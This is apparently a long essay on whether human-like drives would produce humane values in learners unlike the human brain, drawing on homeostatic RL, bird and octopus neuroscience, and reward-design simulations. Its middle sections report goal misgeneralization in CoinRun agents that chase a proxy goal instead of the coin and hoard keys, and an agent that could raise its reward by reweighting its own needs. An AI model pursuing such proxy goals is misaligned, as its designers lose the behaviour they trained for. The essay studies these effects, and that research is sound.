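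So a rat and this planner could have identical drives for salt and water and still choose differently. The rat's drive responds to outcomes a few seconds ahead, while the planner's responds to outcomes as far ahead as its world model can predict. This difference could matter a good deal for social drives. A planner with a copied Sympathy Reward might act on the predicted feelings of people it would affect in ten years, whereas a person would need habits, principles or other people's disapproval to do the same. The planner might also pursue those predicted feelings more single-mindedly than a person could, because human drives respond only to the near future.

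### Agents with simulated needs

Naoto Yoshida and his colleagues have trained artificial networks on rewards of this kind. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes their "neural homeostat" as sensing its surroundings, its own movements and its internal state, and learning to keep that internal state stable. The paper also reports that a simple reward for capturing food does not lead to homeostatic behavior, as one would expect, since such a reward gives the agent no reason to stop eating. The paper's own agent looks for food while coping with tired muscles and lack of sleep. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies the approach to feeding over long periods. These agents show that a network trained by backpropagation can learn from a bodily drive, but they provide little evidence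 about how much the learner matters, since the researchers were studying the reward.

Two agents with the same needs and set points can choose differently if only one of them can compromise between its needs. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents made of several sub-agents, each of which learns to meet one need and competes with the others over what to do next. An agent that is 6 units short of food and 8 units short of water might have to choose between 2 units of water and a bowl of soup that supplies 1.5 units of each. By Keramati and Gutkin's formula, the soup is worth about 26.6 and the water about 22.5, so a unified agent takes the soup. In a divided agent, each sub-agent might instead bid according to how much an option reduces the squared distance from its own set point, with the highest bid winning. The thirst sub-agent would then bid 28 for the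 water and 21.75 for the soup, and the hunger sub-agent would bid 15.75 for the soup, so the agent would drink the water.

In *Innate-Values-driven Reinforcement Learning Based Cognitive Modeling*, Yang (2024) used the video game VIZDoom to test an agent that learns how much weight to give each of its needs. Its reward is a sum of utilities, each weighted by how much the agent needs it. The agent could therefore earn more reward by giving a high weight to a need that its actions already serve, as if a thirsty person could decide that thirst didn't matter. An agent that could adjust its own sympathy in this way would lack the involuntary reactions in Byrnes's account of the brain.

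The work closest to the report's question about humane values concerns sharing food. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, modeled their first simulation on experiments in which a capuchin monkey with food could share it through a mesh with one that had none. One agent, the possessor, can eat or pass food to its partner. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and at each step a high level has a 10 percent chance of falling to low. If either agent stays low for too long, the run ends. The researchers compared four versions of the possessor:

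- one with a drive for its own energy only;
- one with the same drive that could also observe its partner's energy;
- one that could not observe the partner's energy but had it added to its own drive level, so that D = D(possessor) + 0.5·D(partner);
- one with both the observation and the added term.

The first two rarely passed food. The third passed it often, whether or not the partner needed it, and the fourth learned to pass it mainly when the partner was low on energy. The researchers then placed agents in two larger worlds. In one of them, both agents could move freely, but an agent that ran short of energy could no longer move. Again, neither a selfish drive nor the ability to see the partner's need was enough to produce sharing.

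This is only weak evidence against the idea that empathy arises by default, because Millidge's argument relies on a learner that represents its own state and other people's states in similar ways, and these small networks received the partner's energy as a separate input. The experiment is stronger evidence that a drive can supply concern for another agent in a learner that would not develop it alone. But the researchers wrote that concern into the reward and gave it direct access to the partner's internal state, whereas a machine living with the aunt would have to infer her needs from her face and her words. The added term also covers only energy, so it would give the possessor no reason to help a partner that was well fed but miserable.

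### Does a machine need a body that can fail?

Yoshida and Man start from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's theory that emotions and feelings arise from the regulation of the body. Man and Damasio had applied this theory to robotics in a 2019 article, *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*. In their view, things matter to a creature because its body is vulnerable and it has something to lose. A functionalist would reply that flesh is not essential. A number in a program plays the same role as hunger if it falls when the agent fails to feed itself, limits what the agent can do, and guides its choices.

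Yoshida and Man's definition of vulnerability doesn't seem to require a physical body. They call a body vulnerable if a poor internal state makes that state harder to improve, or, as they put it, if "it gets harder to take care of oneself as one falls apart". Their immobilized agents meet this definition and exist only in software. Experiments on food sharing can't show whether such agents feel anything. A learner without a body might lack internal variables, real consequences of failure, or a body like other people's. Which of these it lacks matters for its values, because each would affect its choices differently.

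Internal variables make satisfaction possible and let the value of salt change with need. They are also easy to add. A language model told in its instructions that its battery is at 9 out of 10 has only a description of such a variable. The number becomes a need only if the model's rewards or choices depend on it.

A learner can face *real consequences* without having internal variables, or the reverse. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) simulated agents of the first kind. In the simulation, a controller with only 20 adjustable numbers steers a body around a virtual dish. The controller's lifetime runs out 20 times more slowly near food, and when it expires, a mutated copy of a surviving controller takes over the body. Controllers receive no reward and cannot sense how long they have left. In one world, the share of time spent near food rose from about 3 percent to between 68 and 86 percent.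 In another, selection favored a constant backward push that happened to hold the body just inside the feeding zone, although a controller that steered by its senses would have done better. The consequences selected whatever kept a controller going, but this required many controllers to expire.

Changes in internal variables can signal danger before anything fails. Keramati and Gutkin simulated a learner that started 30 units from its set point and could move one unit at a time. In a million steps it never got more than 40 units from that point, because each step further away brought a larger penalty than the last. Such signals protect a learner only from dangers that build up gradually.

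The formula for total reward shows that the reverse case is also possible, where an agent has bodily variables but no stake in survival. An agent at its set points starts with D₀ = 0, so its future rewards add up to at most zero, and to less if it ever gets hungry again. If the program just stops when the agent dies, a well-fed agent therefore loses no reward by dying suddenly. Starving still lowers its reward, because D rises before death. The lack of a penalty for death may partly explain why the selfish possessor let its partner starve, even though that ended the run for both. Engineers who wanted the agent to value its survival would have to add such a penalty.

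A vulnerable agent can also be entirely selfish, as the possessors without the added term were. If it needs other people, it may cooperate with them, but perhaps only while the need lasts.

*A similar body* may matter most for understanding what other people need. The two agents in Yoshida and Man's simulations ran on the same kind of energy, so one formula worked for both. Suppose a household robot works best at 15°C and the aunt is comfortable at 22°C. If the robot judged her comfort by its own set point, it would calculate a drive level of 49 for her in a room that suited her perfectly. Something like sympathy would then lead it to turn off her heating. The robot could learn her set point from what she says and does, without sharing it. But it would have to do this for every need in which they differed, including some she had never put into words, whereas a child could often start from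 their own feelings.

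## Comparisons of animals with different brains

Birds and mammals both court mates, fight rivals and look after their young, and they seem to have inherited much of the brain circuitry for these behaviors from a common ancestor about 320 million years ago. The brain regions they use for learning then evolved differently. Comparing a crow with a chimpanzee is therefore a rough version of the ideal test, in which the same drives act on two different kinds of learner of about equal ability.

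*Reciprocal Interactions Between Gut Microbiota and Host Social Behavior* describes two circuits that the biologists O'Connell and Hofmann found to be very similar across vertebrates. One lies mainly in the hypothalamus and midbrain and regulates reproduction, parental care and aggression. The other uses dopamine to signal what is worth an animal's attention. *Navigating Monogamy* groups both into one network with the striatum, the hippocampus and part of the amygdala. Byrnes counts those three as learning regions, so birds and mammals share learning regions as well as drives.

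### The layered cortex and the bird pallium

The largest difference is in the *pallium*, the upper part of the forebrain. In mammals it includes the neocortex, a six-layered sheet of neurons with much the same circuit throughout. *Functional constraints in the evolution of brain circuits* explains that most signals from the thalamus, which relays information from the senses, arrive in the fourth layer. The second and third layers connect to other parts of the cortex, and the two deepest layers send signals out of it.

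A bird's pallium consists of clusters of neurons without the six layers of the mammalian neocortex. Ravens still plan ahead, and chickadees keep track of tens of thousands of hidden seeds. A century ago, the lack of layers led anatomists to suggest that birds act mostly by reflex. Onur Güntürkün, who studies bird brains, told Quanta Magazine that a bird with a 10-gram brain does "pretty much the same as a chimp with a 400-gram brain" (*Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals*, 2025).

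Güntürkün's group found part of the explanation. In *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain*, Stacho, Herold and colleagues (2020) used polarized light to map nerve fibers in pigeons, and injected tracers to follow the connections in pigeons and barn owls (42 pigeons and nine owls in all). In the sensory regions, the fibers ran in two directions at right angles, as they do in the cortex, and a small circuit repeated itself in columns. The circuit was much the same for sight, hearing and touch. One difference from mammals was that the cells that receive sensory input got far more feedback.

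The association and motor areas, which matter more for values because they are closer to planning and choice, did not have this pattern. According to *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain*, the bird region that is the functional counterpart of the prefrontal cortex has no cortical columns, but it has similar connections to the rest of the brain and a very rich supply of dopamine. Some of the dopamine fibers form baskets around single neurons, and the review suggests that these baskets may do the same job as the dopamine fibers that reach particular layers in mammals. If so, two very different brain layouts may assign credit in similar ways.

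The comparison therefore changes some parts of the learner much more than others.

| Part of the brain | Main role in Byrnes's account | Birds compared with mammals |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothalamus and brainstem | Drives | Similar social circuits |
| Striatum | Learned predictors | Inherited from the same ancestor |
| Sensory pallium | World model | Similar circuits in a different layout |
| Association pallium | World model and plans | No cortex-like columns, but similar long-range connections |

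If Byrnes is right that predictors in the striatum help attach drives to concepts, birds and mammals share part of the inherited machinery for doing so. Comparing them then shows more about the effects of changing the world model than about the effects of changing how values attach to it. Both also learn with biological neurons and dopamine, which a transformer lacks.

### One origin or two

Stacho and colleagues suspected that the common ancestor of birds and mammals already had the repeating circuit, but they could not rule out that the two groups evolved it separately. Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 mostly support separate evolution.

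Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, compared how sensory circuits form in chicks, mice and geckos. They gave chick embryos a chemical that marks newly formed cells, at an early, middle or late stage, and later checked where the marked neurons ended up. They used six to eight chicks for each measurement in the main bird region they studied. The earliest neurons in chicks became the part of the circuit that receives sensory input, whereas in mice other neurons form before the ones that receive input. The latest neurons in chicks stay outside the circuit, but in mice they join it and connect it to other parts of the cortex. The chick circuit also grows from a part of the embryo that in mammals produces mostly amygdala and smell-related cortex.

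The other two studies compared cell types. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025) found that birds share most types of inhibitory neurons (cells that quiet other neurons) with mammals and reptiles. Excitatory neuron types outside the hippocampus had diverged. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* used deep learning to compare the stretches of DNA that control genes in each cell type. Excitatory neurons again varied in how closely they matched between birds and mammals, and those in one region of the bird pallium most resembled neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

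How much this settles depends partly on definitions. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues assume that an inherited circuit must also develop in the inherited way, while other researchers treat cells with matching gene activity as the same type wherever they form. When Quanta Magazine asked three specialists whether the results supported the older argument for inheritance or the rival argument, each gave a different answer.

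How the circuits evolved matters less here than what they do now, but a separate origin would give some support to Cannell's view that capable learners face similar demands. Fernando García-Moreno, who led the chick study, compares the two brains to the pyramids of Egypt and South America, whose builders arrived independently at the same stable shape. However, both lineages started from the same kinds of cell, and transformers did not. The convergence also makes birds a less useful comparison, because if their circuits compute much the same things as ours, similar values in birds and mammals would not show that values can survive a large change in the learner.

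### Attachment

*Evolution of Pallial Areas and Networks Involved in Sociality* reports that 90 percent of bird species and 9 percent of mammal species are socially monogamous, meaning that pairs live as partners but may not be sexually faithful. So both kinds of brain can support a bond between partners without guaranteeing one.

Birds also have their own versions of oxytocin and vasopressin, two hormones that affect bonding in mammals. When researchers activated the receptors for these hormones in zebra finches, the birds showed a stronger preference for a partner, became more gregarious, or both. *Reciprocal processes of sensory perception and social bonding* compares zebra finches with prairie voles, small rodents that also form pairs. Both species have the social network described above, but smell is central to the circuit for pair bonding in mammals, while finches have specialized circuits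 for song. This is fairly good evidence that related drives can produce attachment through different senses and different kinds of pallium.

The gap between 9 and 90 percent may reflect differences in parental care rather than in the brain. A bird father can sit on eggs and carry food to the chicks, whereas a mammal father cannot produce milk, so staying with a partner may benefit birds more often. Counting more species would not separate these explanations, because thousands of bird species inherited their type of pallium from one ancestral line, along with eggs and feathers. The comparison therefore provides closer to two data points than thousands on how much the learner matters.

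A bond is also weak evidence of what an animal cares about for its own sake. A finch that stays close to its partner might value the partner's welfare, or just the sound of its song or relief from being alone. The same hormones can also make birds less kind to others, since vasopressin increases aggressive competition for mates in finches. An experiment could separate some of these motives by letting a finch give up food to feed a hungry partner it couldn't see or hear at the time. The finch would first have to learn that its partner was hungry and would receive the food, which may be too difficult for a finch.

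The rats that freed trapped companions came closer to showing concern, but Byrnes has a simpler explanation, which is that a happy squeak is an innate reward. That explanation would be just as hard to rule out in birds. If a rat and a parrot both helped a companion because they liked the sounds it made afterward, their behavior and values would match, but the values would not be humane.

### Drives that evolved with their learners

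In zebra finches, some receptors for the bonding hormones are in parts of the pallium that handle hearing and song, so the hormones can act directly on the learning region as well as on the older circuits beneath it. Over many generations, natural selection could adjust the receptors, the senses and the learning region together, keeping the combinations that led to successful pairs.

The bird evidence is less encouraging for a machine with copied drives because each animal's drives evolved with its own way of learning. A better comparison would put a vole's drives into a finch's brain. If the vole's drive depends on smell to identify a partner, it might not work in a brain specialized for song, and the finch might not bond with any partner, even though both species form pairs in nature. Putting human drives into a transformer would be a similar transplant, but between systems that differ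 much more.

Engineers could adjust the transplanted drives until the machine behaved well, but they would have a few years to do what natural selection did over millions, and their tests would be less varied. They would also need to know which behavior to look for. Natural selection favored animals that left descendants, so it would not have distinguished a finch that valued its partner's welfare from one that valued its partner's song if both raised the same number of chicks.

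### The octopus

Octopuses are a more extreme case because they evolved intelligence independently of all vertebrates. They escape from tanks, unscrew jar lids and carry shells to use as shields. Their brains are made of neurons but otherwise look nothing like ours. Maria Tosches, who studies brain evolution, thinks there are only a few ways to build an intelligent vertebrate brain, but calls the possibilities outside vertebrates "a wild west". Bradley Colquitt, a neuroscientist, hopes octopuses could help identify constraints that apply to every intelligent animal.

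Octopuses are much less helpful as evidence about values, because both their drives and the way they learn differ from ours. Most octopuses live alone, and a mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch, so the young have no parent to become attached to. If an octopus ignores its neighbors, that could be because its brain cannot support attachment or because it has no drive for company.

A drug experiment could do little to separate these explanations. Suppose a drug that makes people sociable also led a few octopuses to spend more time near each other. This would suggest that some very old chemistry influences social approach in both species. But the octopuses might only be less afraid, and a short test under a drug cannot show what an animal has learned to care about. Shared chemistry is also too common to be a sign of shared values. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology,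 and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) notes that even insects share many of the chemical systems behind motivation in vertebrates.

### Are human values built on mammalian ones?

Two of those researchers, Sarma and Hay, had already proposed in *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) that AI designers should start from what mammals have in common. They informally divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. For the mammalian part, they use Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven's list of seven emotional systems: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Care is tenderness toward loved ones, especially offspring. Panic or grief is the pain of separation, which drives animals to seek company.

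Sarma and Hay propose giving an AI a rough model of these values and letting it fill in the details by observing people. They imagine a household robot that correctly infers that the family pet is nutritious, fails to see that the family loves it, and serves it for dinner. A robot that already expected people to form attachments might need fewer examples to avoid this mistake.

Evidence from birds suggests that "mammalian" is too narrow. Birds also care for their young and form lasting bonds, and the circuits behind these behaviors seem to be older than mammals. Sarma and colleagues later allowed that the emotional base might extend to other vertebrates or even further. They also said that a key obstacle was doubt about whether published findings in biology and psychology can be reproduced, and they began collecting studies that deserved to be repeated.

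Sarma and Hay would keep the older emotional systems and replace the higher abilities of the cortex with "AI cognition". Birds give some support to the idea that those systems can work with a different kind of cognition, but an artificial design would differ from a mouse's cortex much more than a chick's pallium does.

The list of seven systems is also too coarse to select humane values. On Panksepp and Biven's account, lions have all seven, yet male lions that take over a pride often kill the cubs. Sarma and Hay don't claim that mammalian values are the same as human ones, and they attribute many of the differences to cognition and history. This makes the learner more important, because the machine would not share our cognition. Some of the difference must also come from how strong each drive is and what triggers it, which the list does not specify.

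The proposal leaves it unclear whether the AI would *have* these values or only expect to find them in people. In the second case, the AI could predict human rage without feeling any, and it would aim to satisfy whatever values it discovered. If it guessed wrong, it could correct itself by watching people. But if rage were one of its own drives, learning that people disapprove of rage would not remove it. Only an AI that has the values would be an example of humanlike drives in a machine that learns differently from a brain.

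Sarma and Hay also hope that a shared base would make human conflicts easier to resolve. If one friend wants Indian food because it is spicy and another wants Italian food for the noodles, Thai food may please both. But people with identical values can also come into conflict because they want the same thing, as when two children each want their aunt's undivided attention.

They do suggest testing the mammalian hypothesis by applying inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behavior, to videos of people, other mammals and non-mammals, and comparing the results. If the goals inferred for parrots were as close to human goals as those inferred for dogs, the base of human values would not be specifically mammalian. But the method would have trouble distinguishing a parrot that cares about its partner from one that only likes its partner's calls, unless the videos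 included situations in which the two would act differently.

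## Simulations: the same reward given to different learners

In a simulation, researchers can change only the learner and keep the reward and the world the same. Even a very small change to the learner can affect behavior. For example, agents trained with two standard learning rules that differ in a single term take different routes past the same cliff.

### Walking past a cliff

Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking* is a software version of a textbook exercise. A player has to cross a grid 4 squares high and 12 squares wide, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff. The player loses 1 point for each step and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends the player back to the start. The shortest route runs along the cliff's edge and takes 13 steps, while the route along the top row takes 17.

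The two rules are called Q-learning and SARSA. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if the player takes action a in situation s. Both usually choose the action with the highest estimate, but they sometimes move at random to find out what happens. After a move from s to s′ that brings reward r, they update the estimate as follows:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·(r + γ·maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

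SARSA: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·(r + γ·Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Q-learning uses the best action available in s′, whatever the player does next, while SARSA uses the action a′ that the player takes next, even if it is random.

Suppose there is no discounting (γ = 1), 10 percent of moves are random, and the player is on the edge with five steps to go. Moving right is worth −5. Moving up or left is worth −7, because it wastes two steps. Moving down is worth −113, which is 100 for the fall and 13 for crossing again. Q-learning values the square at −5. SARSA averages over the moves the player will make, which are right 92.5 percent of the time and each other direction 2.5 percent of the time. This gives about −7.8. The risk on each edge square therefore lowers SARSA's estimate by nearly 3 points, so two such squares are enough to justify the four extra steps needed to take the top row.

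Consistent with this reasoning, Zhong found in *Comparison of Q-learning and SARSA Reinforcement Learning Models on Cliff Walking Problem* that SARSA tends to stay away from the cliff, which takes more steps, while Q-learning is greedy. Q-learning's route along the edge is best only for a player that never moves at random. If 10 percent of moves are random, a player on that route has roughly a 22 percent chance of falling on each crossing.

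Both players lose the same 100 points for a fall, so their different behavior doesn't show that the SARSA player dislikes cliffs more. They differ because SARSA's predictions account for the player's own exploratory mistakes, while Q-learning's assume it will make none. In Gymnasium's optional slippery version, the player sometimes slides sideways whatever move it chose. Q-learning, like SARSA, would learn to allow for those slips, because they are caused by the environment and not by the player's exploration.

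Whether the difference lasts depends on how the random moves end. The textbook chapter *On-Policy Learning* explains that SARSA's estimates depend on how the player is currently exploring. If the random moves gradually died out while learning continued, SARSA would also learn the short route. But if the programmer ended training and random moves at the same moment, SARSA would keep taking the long route to avoid slips that no longer happened. Similarly, a child who sometimes blurts things out might learn to keep conversations with her aunt well away from sore subjects, and still avoid them years after she has learned to control herself.

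### The coin at the end of the level

In cliff walking, both players had experienced everything that mattered. The child and the agent in the aunt's house had a different problem, because the aunt's happiness and her smiles always occurred together during their year of rewards. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) built that problem into a video game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

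The game was CoinRun, which has randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers later put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. It still dodged the enemies, so it had kept its skill but was using it to pursue something other than the coin. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*.

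They also proposed a way to distinguish a wrong goal from a simple breakdown, by testing whether a goal-seeking agent or a fixed set of reactions better explains the behavior. In a small grid world, they calculated a 0.9999 probability of goal-seeking for an agent that went to the goal's old position and 0.07 for one that got stuck after its starting point moved. The calculation becomes impractical in large worlds.

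Agents were much more likely to pursue the coin when it was in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of each level, and the agent then went for coins anywhere. But in a similar maze game, agents trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept heading for the corner until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large area. So how much the reward's position must vary in training depends on the task, and perhaps on the learner.

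Another maze shows more directly that the learner itself affects which of the goals that fit its rewards it comes to pursue. The agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, which excluded cases where the red line was in the way. Its rewards had not favored color over shape. Color may have been easier for the network to detect, since a single pixel has a color but a shape takes several. A learner that detected outlines first might have chosen the red line.

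In the last game, the agent received a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory. Soares had predicted that an AI would turn useful means into ends, and this agent did so with keys. But a person who had grown up short of keys might hoard them too, so the result doesn't show that a brain would have turned a different means into an end.

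### Two goals inside one agent

All of these agents used the same learning method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains an actor and a critic together. Langosco and colleagues could still compare two learners, because the actor and the critic had received the same rewards in the same levels. They showed the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without the coin. Its value estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no noticeable difference.

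The researchers then made the end wall passable. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just in front of the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stopped there or come back to that spot. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. Although the reward was for the coin, the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall and the actor had learned to go right.

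This matters for a comparison with brains because PPO uses the critic only during training, after which the actor makes every decision. In Byrnes's account, the brain's critic scores each plan as the person considers it. A learner that used this same critic to score its plans would presumably have stopped at the wall. Two machines could therefore learn the same estimates from the same drives and still pursue different goals, depending on whether those estimates guide their decisions or only their training.

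Changing the training method can also change the goal. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained with the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) learned to go for the coin. The agent trained first on levels with the coin at the right, then, without any information about reward, on levels with the coin elsewhere. This gave it more experience than an ordinary agent, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the method. Seeing the coin away from the end of the level may have been enough to reveal that the two were separate possible goals.

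The network's random starting connections seem to have mattered little in the original experiments, since Langosco and colleagues saw the same behavior with several random seeds. None of these experiments changed only the network's architecture. The maze with the yellow gem would suit such a test well. Researchers could train a transformer and a standard vision network on the yellow line until they did equally well, then compare how often each chose color over shape.

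### The best reward for a limited learner

So far, the reward has been fixed and the question has been what different learners make of it. One can also fix the result and ask which reward each learner needs to achieve it. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined the best reward for a learner A as

r\*(A) = arg maxᵣ E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of A's whole life if A learns from reward r, F measures how successful that life was, and E is the average over the worlds A might be born into. For an animal, F would be reproductive success, and natural selection would be the process that searches for the best reward. The formula depends on A, so the best reward can differ between two learners in the same worlds.

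Rewarding success itself did not work best for the agents that Singh and colleagues simulated. In one experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its success was the number of steps on which it was not hungry. Water did not count toward success, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, and every one that did better than the best reward based on food alone also penalized thirst. The best penalty was small, about 0.04. When a reward made quenching thirst too attractive, the agent spent so much time drinking that it ate too little.

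With enough time, the agent could have learned from food alone that water was useful, because its learning rule eventually finds the best behavior. The thirst penalty helped because the agent learned slowly relative to its lifespan. In another experiment, food appeared in boxes only during the second half of the agent's life. The best reward made opening boxes attractive from the beginning, so the agent in effect played with them until food appeared.

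In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010), Sorg, Singh and Lewis studied the learner's limits more directly. A simulated bird looked for worms at the ends of three dead-end corridors. After it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The bird could not see a worm until it reached the worm's square, and it kept no record of which corridors it had just checked. The researchers tried adding a reward for actions the bird had not recently taken in its current position.

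| Bird | Worms eaten in 200,000 steps (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 1,200 |
| Reward for eating only | 2 |
| Best mixture of eating and variety | 14,900 |
| Keeps track of where it has looked | 23,100 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random, because it planned with an inaccurate model of where the worms were and got stuck. To get as many worms as possible, a designer had to reward the bird mostly for variety, with a weight of 0.989 on variety and only 0.147 on eating in the best mixture.

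The same drive can hurt a more capable learner. Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with a biscuit three squares to its right and a wall three squares to its left. Eating the biscuit gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. The agent also gets a bonus of 0.2 for entering a new square, and a very small bonus for returning to an old one that grows with the time since its last visit.

| How far the agent looks ahead | Steps to the biscuit without the bonus | Steps with the bonus |
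|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 17 on average | 6 on average |
| 9 steps | 3 | At least 9 |

Without the bonus, the short-sighted agent wanders at random until it is next to the biscuit. With the bonus, it sweeps the corridor in one direction and then the other, which takes either 3 or 9 steps. The far-sighted agent goes straight to the biscuit without the bonus. With the bonus, going straight there earns 1.6, while visiting the squares on the left first earns at least 2.2, so the agent visits those squares first.

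Sorg and colleagues found half of this pattern when they let the bird see the worm but limited how many steps ahead it could plan. An extra reward made no difference to a bird that could not plan at all, because it moved at random whatever the reward. The extra reward helped birds with intermediate limits, and some of them did as well as birds that had only the plain reward but could plan two steps further. A bird that could plan eight steps ahead already behaved perfectly, so no extra reward could improve it.

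### Are human drives fitted to human learners?

If natural selection tuned our drives to make up for the limits of our brains, some of them might work badly in a different kind of learner. Curiosity is a plausible example, because it makes people look for information before they know what it is for. A machine that could calculate the value of information might not need curiosity, and might spend too long exploring new things if it had it.

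Another experiment by Sorg and colleagues suggests how a drive could come to fit a weakness in the learner's world model. Their bird could not distinguish between the two squares of a dark room, and kept going in and out, trying to come out the other side. The best reward penalized places where the bird's predictions were often wrong. With that aversion, the bird took the long way around and ate more than six times as many worms. A bird that could find its way through the room might avoid a good shortcut if it were given the same aversion.

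The dark-room reward also worked nearly as well in another world, where a strong fan, rather than darkness, made the bird's predictions fail. The reward suited the bird's weakness in both worlds, which supports the idea that a drive can be fitted to a learner. But the fit isn't always close. In a task where a jointed arm had to swing its tip above a line, Sorg and colleagues varied how finely the learner divided the arm's positions and speeds. The best reward they found was about the same at every setting, the height of the tip minus 0.1, and it helped at all but the coarsest.

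These birds are weak evidence about human social drives. The researchers searched through small sets of possible rewards, while natural selection had to modify the circuits our ancestors already had, so some human drives may be leftovers that never served any purpose well. The argument also applies more to some drives than to others. A drive to eat rewards something the body needs, however clever the animal is, whereas a drive for variety mostly makes up for poor memory or planning. Nobody knows which of these two drives sympathy resembles more. If sympathy evolved partly because people could not calculate the long-term benefits of cooperation, better planners might never have evolved it.

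A poorly fitted drive could still produce humane values. Singh and colleagues define "best" as best at whatever F measures, which for natural selection is leaving descendants. Engineers who give a machine sympathy are not trying to maximize its descendants, and they might consider it a success if sympathy made the machine less efficient at getting what it would otherwise want. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues distinguish the reward a designer uses to evaluate an agent from the reward that guides the agent. By that distinction, an exact copy of human drives is one candidate for guiding a machine toward humane behavior, and the best one for a transformer may look quite different. This supports Byrnes's advice to adapt the drives instead of copying them.

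### Artificial fish that join a shoal

Most of the evidence so far has been about divergence, but *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines* (McGraw, Lee and Wood, 2023) reports a similarity between artificial networks and real animals. It starts from a 2004 study by Engeszer and colleagues, who raised newly hatched zebrafish for several months with companions of one of two pigment types. The fish later preferred the type they had grown up with, regardless of their own pigment type.

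McGraw and colleagues copied the rearing conditions in a video game engine. They raised four orange and four blue virtual fish, with each color in its own small white cup. Each fish saw through a 64 × 64 pixel camera on its head and could swim forward and turn. A network trained with PPO controlled each fish. The fish's only reward was for curiosity, which the researchers measured by how badly a second network predicted what the fish would see next.

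After a million steps, the researchers stopped all learning and tested each artificial fish 1,000 times between a shoal of 11 fish of the familiar color and a shoal of 11 fish of the other color. On average, the fish spent 85.9 percent of their time nearer the familiar color. Five spent more than 90 percent of their time there, and the other three spent between 55 and 63 percent. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since the average would be at most about 85 percent even if the five had spent all their time near the familiar shoal, but the discrepancy is too small to matter. When the researchers put all eight fish in one tank, each stayed closer to fish of its own color.

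A small network and a zebrafish, raised in similar surroundings, developed the same kind of preference. McGraw and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning, an internal motive such as curiosity, and early experience with companions can be enough to produce social grouping. This counts against the assumption that a social preference always needs a social drive. The experiment matched the surroundings and the test, but it did not compare the same drives in different learners, because a zebrafish also has hunger, fear and perhaps an innate attraction to other fish.

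The artificial fish may also have chosen the familiar color for a different reason than zebrafish do. A preference for the familiar is odd in a learner rewarded for surprise. The likely explanation is that other fish were the least predictable things in a plain white cup, so each fish learned to approach moving shapes of the color it saw there. The researchers then froze the networks, and the habit remained. If learning had continued during the test, the unfamiliar color might have been more surprising, and the fish might have switched sides. A zebrafish never stops learning, so its preference must persist in some other way. On this reading, the artificial fish resemble the CoinRun agent, which also kept going to where the reward used to be.

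Three of the eight fish had only a weak preference for their own kind, although all eight had the same architecture, learning rule and curiosity reward. The fish differed in the random strengths of their starting connections and in what they experienced as they grew up. Those differences were enough that one fish hardly ever left its own kind while another barely preferred it. Since a fish's early choices affect what it sees later, a small difference at the start could have grown. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the starting connections from the effect of experience.

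### How far toy tasks carry

More experience would reduce some of these differences but not others. An agent that goes to the end of the level will learn about the coin if a few coins appear elsewhere, and a SARSA player will learn the short route if it gradually stops making random moves. These differences come from how a learner fills gaps in its experience or allows for its own exploration. No amount of practice would let the bird remember where it has looked, because that limit is part of its design. A better design could remove the limit, but a drive that had compensated for it might then hinder the bird.

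For a machine with humanlike drives, the gaps are the more worrying problem because experience cannot fill all of them. Moving 2 percent of the coins is easy. The equivalent in the aunt's house would be a few occasions when she was happy without smiling, or smiled without being happy, and the reward followed her happiness. Engineers could arrange some of these, but other situations are too dangerous to rehearse. In those, the machine's behavior would depend on its learner's biases, as the maze agent's did when it chose color over shape.

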